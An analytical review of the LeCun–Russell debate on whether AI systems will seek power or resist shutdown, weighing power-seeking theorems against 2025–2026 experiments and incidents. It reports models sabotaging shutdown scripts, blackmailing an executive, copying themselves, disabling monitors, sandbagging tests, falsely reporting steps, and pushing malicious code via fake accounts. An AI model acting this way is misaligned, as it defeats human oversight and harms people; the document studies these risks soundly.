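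But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and then neither position includes the other. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares the power to veto one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely, with the power to boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. The expected values are:

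| The agent's goals | Veto one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which position offers "more power" in a sense that predicts behaviour.

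The problem shrinks as the power available to an agent grows. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty can both veto outcomes and boost their chances, so agents of both kinds want to be in its position. Tarsney concluded that the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems that have a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less useful for systems in a world with many rivals, like the present one, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. This partly supports Zador, who had pointed to retaliation and protector robots, but only while machines have rivals that can stop them.

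Tarsney also disagreed with Gallow about how likely power-seeking must be to justify worry. He wrote that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". But he allowed that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza will each happily accept any topping another suggests, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

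### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepted that power would help many agents and asked what follows. He had already examined the theorems in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In the later paper he separated three claims that people often run together:

- power would make many agents more likely to achieve their goals;
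- many agents are likely to pursue power;
- many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow similarly observed that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but that he doesn't intend to try to become one because trying would take too much time and might fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners' welfare. Nate Sharadin raised a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argued that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote"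 a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

Thorstad then tested the shuffling argument by imagining that the single "off" state was replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either engineers could remove the danger by telling machines about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat its states as much the same as being off. Thorstad found the second answer more plausible, but it undermines the counting, because the value of n in the formula n/(n + 1) depends on how finely somebody has divided up the world, and an agent may not care about those divisions.

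Thorstad's other objection is that an agent's behavior depends on the values it actually has, not on how they could be shuffled. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most shuffles of its values would have kept it running. Thorstad valued helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the shuffles make some crime the best option, but he is no more likely to commit one. The proportion would matter only if he could easily have ended up with the shuffled values, which he thought implausible given his upbringing.

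This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as forecasts, and it is consistent with Turner's reservations. But Thorstad's comparison assumes that training shapes a machine roughly as his upbringing shaped him. As evidence, he reported that the language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a task to finish. Thorstad aimed only to show that the leading arguments for catastrophe fall short, not that machines will be safe.

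### What is left of the 2019 claims

Neither random desires nor Dreamland affects Russell's "simple mathematical observation". The later theorems extend his point from one goal to at least half of all shuffled goals, and often far more, but they rely on assumptions that he didn't need for the coffee robot. They also contradict his 2017 statement that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, because being off is best for some goals in every one of these models. Olds's "almost any" is defensible when "off" is one of a great many distinct endings and nobody has steered the machine towards it.

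Zador wrote that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal were a "set of measure 0", meaning that a randomly drawn scenario has zero probability of being one of them. He may be right about a robot that cares only about coffee, because his forcefield would serve it as well at less risk. But he is wrong if the robot could want anything at all. Gallow proved that when Sia's desires can extend to her own acts, each of n available acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the one she prefers, however terrible that act is. With three acts, the probability is at least 25% for each.

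The theorems concern staying switched on and keeping options open. Killing everyone is only one conceivable way to do that, as Zador said, so the theorems give it no special support. They support Russell's worry about a machine that nobody can switch off much more than they support the fear of extermination that Zador was attacking.

A claim about most goals also needs a probability distribution over goals, and neither man gave one. Turner's proofs count every permutation of the rewards equally, but the machines people build get their goals from training. Researchers can find out how those goals are distributed only by training machines and observing what they do when someone tries to turn them off.

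## Do trained AI systems protect themselves without being told to?

In 2019 nobody could settle by experiment whether trained AI systems protect themselves without being told to. LeCun objected that engineers trained every system in advance, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent its own strategies in the real world. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he blamed the learning methods, which worked in games but were "way too inefficient" outside them.

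Russell called one of LeCun's arguments, apparently this one, "very weak", because Russell's own argument applied to any machine that optimises a fixed objective, however it worked. That defends the logic well, but it leaves open whether the machines people later built would optimise a fixed objective.

People have now built machines that act on their own. An AI agent is typically a language model connected to tools, such as email or a web browser, that works through a task over many steps. Organisations use agents to schedule work, update customer records and edit files. In July 2026 one agent, stuck on a test problem, devised its own plan and pursued it on the live internet, which LeCun had said no machine could do. Part of his description still holds, because developers do most of the training in advance. But the model receives its task later, in words, and has to work out how to do it.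 It may or may not protect itself in the process, as Russell's coffee robot would.

### A decision about itself

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is one of the broadest tests to date. In it, 15 models from six developers made decisions about their own future. In each of 142 scenarios, an agent works for a simulated human and learns that the step the human needs will get the agent shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The human then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, the human needs a hospital pharmacy agent to report faults in its own dose checks.

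Zhang and colleagues counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the change as self-preservation, whatever the reason. They also counted cases where an agent protested and then complied. They used one AI model to judge the conversations, and fixed rules to check from the log of the agent's actions whether the human got the necessary result.

Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those, or about 18% of all episodes, the step the human needed never happened. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 was near the top at 61% and Claude Opus 5.5 was near the bottom.

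This spread fits neither man's simplest claim. A rate of 4% is hard to explain if, as Russell said in 2017, any goal at all gives a machine an effective reason to preserve itself. But every model resisted when asked to give up access or computing power, so if the behaviour appears only where a designer has put it in, all six developers must have done so. Agents resisted that request in 69% of episodes, more often than any other, while resistance to shutdown requests ranked near the middle. Omohundro and Bostrom had both listed resources alongside survival as things an AI would tend to seek.

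Most of the resistance was much less extreme than disabling a human. In 35% of the self-preservation episodes, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it reported a step it had not taken. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions in which the change was already scheduled, so the agent had to intervene to stop it. The agent then blocked the change in fewer than half of the self-preservation cases, compared with 82% when it only had to do nothing.

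Some of these cases may not be self-protection. Weak models sometimes ended the conversation early. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human in 43% of its cases, which Zhang and colleagues counted as delay because the human had already delegated it. Russell might well have counted some of these as successes, because his proposed remedy is a machine that leaves such decisions to people.

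### Maths problems and a shutdown script

A simpler experiment by Palisade Research is closer to the coffee robot. Palisade asked models to solve a series of maths problems, then warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to comply. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

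*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a larger version of the experiment with thirteen models. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included a request to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

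Yet Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the stricter wording. The figures probably conflict because Palisade tried its instructions in two places, the user's message and the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. If so, much the same words nearly always worked in one place and nearly always failed in the other. The coffee robot's behaviour depends on probabilities and rewards, and nothing in Russell's model would make it so sensitive to where an instruction appears.

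Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the instructions were the problem. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes their similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save work first, so their figures look worse than Palisade's.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
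| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Model told that it must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Model told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task, with the original instructions | 100% |

With the clearer wording, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 episodes each. (With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.) When Gemini disobeyed the ordinary instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. The researchers concluded that it had been given two conflicting instructions without a clear priority between them. They thought this could lead to accidents, but saw little evidence that the model valued its own survival.

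They did not claim to have ruled that out, or that their wording would work everywhere. In their setup, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own. Palisade had also considered ambiguity and thought it "can't be the whole explanation".

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that wanting to stay on to finish a task is itself instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that telling a model to accept shutdown overrides that reasoning in one case but doesn't show that the model doesn't reason that way. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow form, in which shutdown would stop the model from doing its current task, from a general form, in which training has made the model tend to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow form explained everything the researchers had seen.

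Russell's coffee robot has only the narrow form of self-preservation. If ambiguity is the right explanation, Russell was right that a task alone can make a system protect itself, since nobody gave these models a survival instinct. LeCun was right about how to fix it, because a sentence about priorities served the same purpose as his "simple terms in the objective". The last row of the table also confirms his remark that the robot can be turned off once the coffee has arrived.

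It is uncertain how far this finding generalizes. Thorstad pointed out that the experiment used a single task in which no serious harm was possible, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. However, Palisade found some resistance in a robot in December 2025. Instructions reduced this resistance but did not eliminate it. Palisade's researchers suspect that training on maths and programming is partly responsible. Such training mostly rewards correct final answers, so it may also reward getting around obstacles.

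### The task or the agent itself

The general form of the claim predicts that a model will protect itself even when doing so doesn't help with its task. DeepMind's last version showed no sign of this, but some of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons did.

In one comparison, an agent took a short knowledge test. It gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when doing well meant that a successor would take over and the agent would lose its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). When the score had no such consequence, it did so in 5%. Trying to complete the task can't easily explain the difference, because deliberately failing a test is a poor way to complete it. In another comparison, agents labelled transcripts for training a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes if the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% if it would monitor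 another agent or a human employee.

Other comparisons point the opposite way. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary tool (64%) as when it threatened the agent itself (51%). Much of what Zhang and colleagues counted as self-preservation therefore protected work or people, and refusing to delete a clinic's only records would probably be somewhat praiseworthy in a human employee.

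The researchers also changed what the agent stood to lose. Across twelve scenarios, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode halved the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%. The coffee model predicts a fall, because a restricted agent can still do part of its work. But the reasons agents gave suggest that they did not want to survive only for the sake of the task. If they had, they should have cited the task less often, yet they still cited it in 12% of episodes, while the share in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%. When the researchers instead made the work less likely to fail without the agent, agents cited the task about half as often, and how often they cited their own fate did not change.

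Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Still, the behaviour changed as the stated reasons would predict, which suggests at least two causes. One is the narrow instrumental reasoning that Russell described. A second would be a concern for continuing to operate that goes beyond the task. Russell's argument doesn't require this concern, but it would count more against LeCun's view because it would resemble the survival motive that he and Zador expected machines to lack.

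Other results on threats to the agent conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite Mia Hopman and colleagues, who nearly eliminated covert misconduct in one model, under one prompt, by removing a threat of deletion. They also cite Jonas Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who found that telling agents they would be permanently terminated had no clear effect on how often they broke rules to take a shortcut. The effect of a threat may differ between models. When a restricted mode replaced deletion, Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked outcomes 39 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior hardly changed.

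### Blackmail and borrowed motives

The best-known experiment on self-preservation is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. According to Chin, Anthropic gave each of 16 models from several developers a business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In one version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

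The researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful ways to reach the goal, and they had not seen this kind of behaviour in real use. An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not end it. In separate tests, the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful conduct, and so was a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction, which led models to leak confidential documents. The second result resembles Russell's fear that a machine with a fixed objective will treat people who want to change course as an obstacle.

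The blackmail figures no longer describe the newest models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reported in May 2026 that training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models have rates at or near zero. But Anthropic's researchers found other misconduct in tests of agents, including secret tampering with code.

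Since training on stories helped, the behaviour may itself come from stories. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people, and machines like HAL, fighting to survive. A model that finds a shutdown plan and a secret affair in one inbox may be acting as a character in such a story would. The evidence is indirect, because Anthropic taught principles along with the stories, and training can replace a behaviour regardless of what caused it.

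Role-play is a related explanation. A model told to pursue a goal at all costs may take the instruction as describing a character to play. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on OpenAI's o1. When o1 had a strongly worded goal and found signs that its developers would replace it, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, and this fell below 1% without the strong wording. Role-play would explain the fall, but so would ordinary pursuit of a goal, because a model that gives a goal less weight has less reason to defend it.

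If imitation is the main cause, LeCun and Zador were right about where the motive originated. Evolution gave it to humans, and machines picked it up from what humans wrote. That would fit LeCun's more recent view that language models emulate people, and it would suggest that machines trained in other ways might not have the problem. But LeCun and Zador also reassured readers in their op-ed that no machine would have such a motive unless somebody built it in, and here developers would have done so by accident. Russell's argument would gain little support, since his coffee robot has nobody to imitate. Blackmail by an agent that reads someone's emails would harm that person whether or not the agent was playing a part.

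Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence but it has serious flaws. The rating does not mean that the danger is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The reviewers also favoured influential studies, which tend to have striking results.

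### Harmful means to an assigned end

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network to retrieve a piece of protected data. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

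Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

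This was not self-preservation, because nobody was threatening to shut the model down. According to AISI, the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set". Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone or specifically instructed it not to. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. This bears on Olds and Russell's wider thesis that a system will pick up harmful subgoals because they help it achieve a harmless goal.

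On 23 October AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of why the model had done this. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a puzzling part of the model's reasoning, where it described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. If Mythos 5 had good reason to believe they were simulated, the incident would be an honest mistake.

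To find out, the researchers replayed the situation in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once the summary included about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in all 25 replays that included all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

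The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file the project kept for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the faulty arguments Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suggested that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they lacked access to the training data that could confirm this.

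The objective of Russell's coffee robot gives no weight to the human, so the robot can disable one without first deciding that the human is not real. Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with the attack and still carry it out, which suggests that training had taught it something about harm that did not reliably govern its actions. Russell's prediction about the conduct therefore holds up better than his description of the machine. LeCun expected that handlers could train machines "to behave properly", but here the training seems to have worked better on the model's answers than on its behaviour.

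Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never did. When Mythos 5 held back, it had mostly met or expected practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Zador had expected robots to show the kind of restraint Mythos 5 did, which weakens as models become more capable.

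### When the model suspects a test

Awareness of being tested complicates all of these results because it can push behaviour in either direction. A model that treats a shutdown notice as part of a puzzle may try to get around it. In DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the episodes in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of the failures that remained after researchers added an instruction to accept shutdown. A model that suspects its good behaviour is being tested may be more careful. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it described the scenario as real, compared with 6.5% of those where it described the scenario as a test.

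Those figures for Claude show only a correlation, and something else about the runs may have affected both the description and the blackmail. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect directly by telling agents that they were in an evaluation, which lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning they could read called almost every episode a test but protected themselves anyway. Test awareness is unlikely to explain most of what they found.

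Suspicion of being tested may account for more of the improvement since Mythos 5. That model considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated hacking exercises. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. The answer matters most to LeCun's side of the argument, because the newest models' low scores are its best evidence that developers can remove the problem through training.

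The high scores also require careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have treated the exercise as a game with no victims. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had written that a real person was part of a simulation, and in 0.76% of its internal use, OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in one.

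## Would designers build in adequate safeguards and correct mistakes in time?

If the newest models do behave better, their improvement is the kind of correction that LeCun's main defence relied on. He accepted that a badly designed robot might resist shutdown. But in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and only someone "rather incompetent" would leave out a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He also thought machines would be far easier to correct than people, whom parents and lawmakers can only influence from outside.

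LeCun's defence fails only if designers miss something important and then don't correct it in time. Engineers who can correct mistakes quickly don't need to foresee every problem, and they can work more slowly if they foresee nearly all of them.

### Brakes and jetliners

LeCun compared Russell's warning to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. That is true, he wrote, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

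Mallah's answer about "too many caveats" was that writing the safeguards is harder than remembering to include them. A penalty covers only the specified act, as the coffee robot's shielded switch showed. To penalise harm in general, designers must define harm in a way that a machine can measure. A brake only has to reduce speed, which engineers can check on a test track, but a machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find harmful actions that its designers forgot to penalise.

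LeCun's examples of mistakes with new technology were early jetliners that lost their wings, cars without seat belts and roads without speed limits. Engineers and governments did fix these problems, and flying became very safe. But they usually learned what to fix from people's deaths, and sometimes they fixed the wrong thing first. The first jetliner, the de Havilland Comet, had a fatal weakness in its fuselage, not its wings. After one broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, the airline grounded the fleet and the manufacturer made dozens of modifications. Flights resumed in March, and another Comet broke up in April. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue only after that.

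The Comet supports LeCun's view that engineers eventually get things right. It also shows that a competent, well-motivated team can believe it has corrected a fault when it hasn't.

### Facebook's objectives

Facebook served as a test case within the thread. LeCun wrote that the company had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited clickbait and begun to favour content shared by friends over content sent directly by publishers.

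Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. He wrote that the platform, though not super-smart, was super-powerful because it connected with billions of people for hours every day, yet its makers had given it a bad objective. LeCun found the story "unremarkable" because bad side effects had emerged and people had taken measures against them.

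Russell was right that capable people can deploy a wrong objective in a very powerful system. Whether LeCun was right about the correction depends on how well the new objective worked, which Facebook was already using by the time of the debate. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

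In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described how this worked, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. The system gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people involved were. A pleasant post with 100 likes and two substantial comments would score 100 + 60 = 160. A post that starts a quarrel might get only 20 likes, but with ten angry reactions and 20 substantial comments it would score 20 + 50 + 600 = 670, and so be rated the more meaningful interaction.

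Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and European political parties told the company that they had begun posting more negative material because it did better. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook made that change for civic and health content in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it widely if doing so would substantially reduce the formula's measure of meaningful social interactions.

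The Washington Post reported in October 2021 on a smaller correction at Facebook. In 2017 the company had started to count an angry reaction as five likes. It cut the weight to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero in September of that year. After the last cut, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. The correction took about three years, though it seems to have done the company very little harm.

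Facebook denied that its ranking formula had caused society's divisions, and some evidence supports this. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with the company removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. They reported in Science in 2023 that these users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but became no less polarised. The experiment can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because politicians would then write different posts. Companies can also undo their corrections. Facebook started to reduce political content in 2021, but in January 2025 its parent company, Meta, reversed that policy and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme.

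On the whole, this record favours Russell. Facebook replaced one flawed objective with another, and the shift towards friends' content that LeCun offered as a remedy was part of the new problem. LeCun was right that people could change the objective whenever they chose. The feed did nothing to prevent changes, and the delays came from disagreement among people and the company's reluctance to give up a metric it valued. The case is therefore good evidence that corrections can come late, but it doesn't show whether a machine would obstruct them.

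### Corporations, laws and children

Russell used climate change to answer LeCun's claim that existential threats have to be explicitly designed. He wrote that people created corporations to maximise profit, a fixed objective, and that nobody meant them to endanger humanity. Yet fossil-fuel companies, he argued, had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and run a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race". He had just been to a meeting where experts thought it too dangerous even to develop technology for dimming sunlight, because the companies would use its existence to argue for burning more carbon.

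LeCun drew the opposite lesson from corporations, because societies revise the laws, contracts and penalties that shape corporate behavior when loopholes appear. But he added that this "occasionally fails", and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. That is hard to reconcile with his claim about explicit design, because presumably nobody designs corporations and governments to threaten humanity.

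The history of the ozone layer counts against the claim about design but supports LeCun's wider argument. Nobody designed chlorofluorocarbons, once common in fridges and spray cans, to destroy the ozone layer. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, governments agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987, and the layer is now recovering. Limiting them was easier than cutting carbon emissions because few companies made them and substitutes existed. Russell's qualification that taxes and fines work "unless the offender is too powerful" fits both cases. The analogy with law is therefore reassuring mainly about machines that remain weaker than the institutions governing them.

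LeCun also compared the problem to bringing up children, whose "hardwired values" adults fix by teaching them how to behave. Bengio liked the idea of training part of a machine's objective in the same way, and hoped that learned values would cope better with unforeseen situations than hard rules. Another commenter, Yuri Barzov, objected that children spoiled by rewards can grow up to be criminals. Parents also have advantages that LeCun didn't mention. Children inherit much the same social instincts as their parents, and are small and weak while most of the teaching happens.

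LeCun thought machines had an even greater advantage because engineers could "physically modify their firmware". That description fits Facebook's points formula, where someone could change a five to a zero, better than it fits a large neural network. Engineers can edit the objective they use in training, but what the network learned is spread over billions of numbers, and no single number stands for "don't deceive people". To correct bad behavior, they usually have to train the network again and check whether the behavior has gone, which is more like teaching than LeCun's comparison suggests. They can still do things that no parent can, such as restoring yesterday's version or testing a thousand copies.

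### Guardrails as a design

LeCun later developed his claim into a design. His 2022 position paper on autonomous machine intelligence describes a machine with a world model, which predicts what would follow from an action, and a cost module, which scores the predicted situation s. Lower scores are better. The score has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The designers write the intrinsic cost (IC), which works rather like pain or hunger. The trainable critic (TC) learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. If a household robot has an intrinsic cost for falling, its critic will learn to predict a high cost for standing at the top of the stairs. The robot simulates several sequences of actions, adds up the predicted costs of each, and starts on the sequence with the lowest total.

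LeCun specified that neither learning nor outside modification should alter the intrinsic cost, so that the machine could not drift into bad behaviour. This would stop a machine from training away its own safeguards, but it is an odd choice for someone who had insisted in 2019 that objectives must be updatable. The critic can learn, but only to predict the intrinsic cost, so training it further may improve the machine's foresight without supplying anything the designers left out. Another module can change how much each term of the intrinsic cost counts for the task at hand, so a mistake there could weaken a safeguard.

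By July 2025 he was describing the idea as objective-driven AI with guardrails. In the interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he told Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic that such a system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". One way to write this is

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), subject to G(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

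where G measures how far a predicted situation breaks a guardrail. A penalty can be outweighed if the task is valuable enough, but a constraint rules a plan out however much coffee it would deliver. LeCun called this architecture "safe by construction".

He also said that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he thought people could solve it. He had moved some way from the "simple terms" he relied on in 2019 and closer to Russell and Rossi, who thought the hard part was deciding what the terms should be.

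The constraint applies to situations the machine predicts. A harmful plan will pass if the world model fails to predict the harm, or if the model predicts it but G fails to flag it. Searching for the plan that scores best on the machine's objective makes this second kind of error more likely to matter. Suppose that 3,000 harmful plans would all score better than any safe one, and that G wrongly passes each with a probability of only 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The machine will then choose a harmful plan, because it scores better than every safe one. Real errors would not be independent, but a guardrail that looks reliable on typical plans can still fail when a machine compares thousands of them.

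LeCun had said that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world, while AI had almost no regulation. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems also needed testing and official approval, and that chatbots didn't because the risk of major harm from them was small. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gave a more favorable example of regulation. Automatic emergency brakes that use the kind of neural network he had pioneered became mandatory in Europe, and he credited them with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions.

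Researchers have built parts of LeCun's design. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from video to predict events in an abstract form, and a version with some robot training could plan how to move objects to match a picture of the goal. The work demonstrated the world model and the planning, but not guardrails against harming people. In 2026 LeCun, by then executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, told James Manyika of Google that planning towards a chosen target was essential. He thought the field still needed "a few conceptual breakthroughs" to reach the kind of intelligence he wanted. He expected people to remain the machines' "boss" even if the machines were better at solving problems.

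The most capable AI systems in use are built around language models, and LeCun told Thompson that the prompt only weakly specified their objectives. His design can't make those systems safe. He was relaxed about them in 2025 because they could not do much harm, but that reason weakens as models become more capable.

### What developers did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether developers would slow down to deal with safety problems. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk,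 noted that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), however, she thought there were still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. The companies sacrificed speed to make these corrections soon after they learned of a problem, much as LeCun had predicted.

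But LeCun's method can't start until somebody notices a problem, and the companies did not always notice soon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that happened in January and came to light in August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million and found no other cases as serious. A security blog's reading of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also notes an unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (a filter that screens for dangerous content).

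Commercial pressure, which Mallah had raised in 2019, also affects how cautious companies are. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. One company's refusal may also achieve little. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives the example of the US Defense Department, which cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

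*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several of Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company. One is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and a delay to its Mythos model. Developers accept costs for safety, but they want to decide for themselves when to stop.

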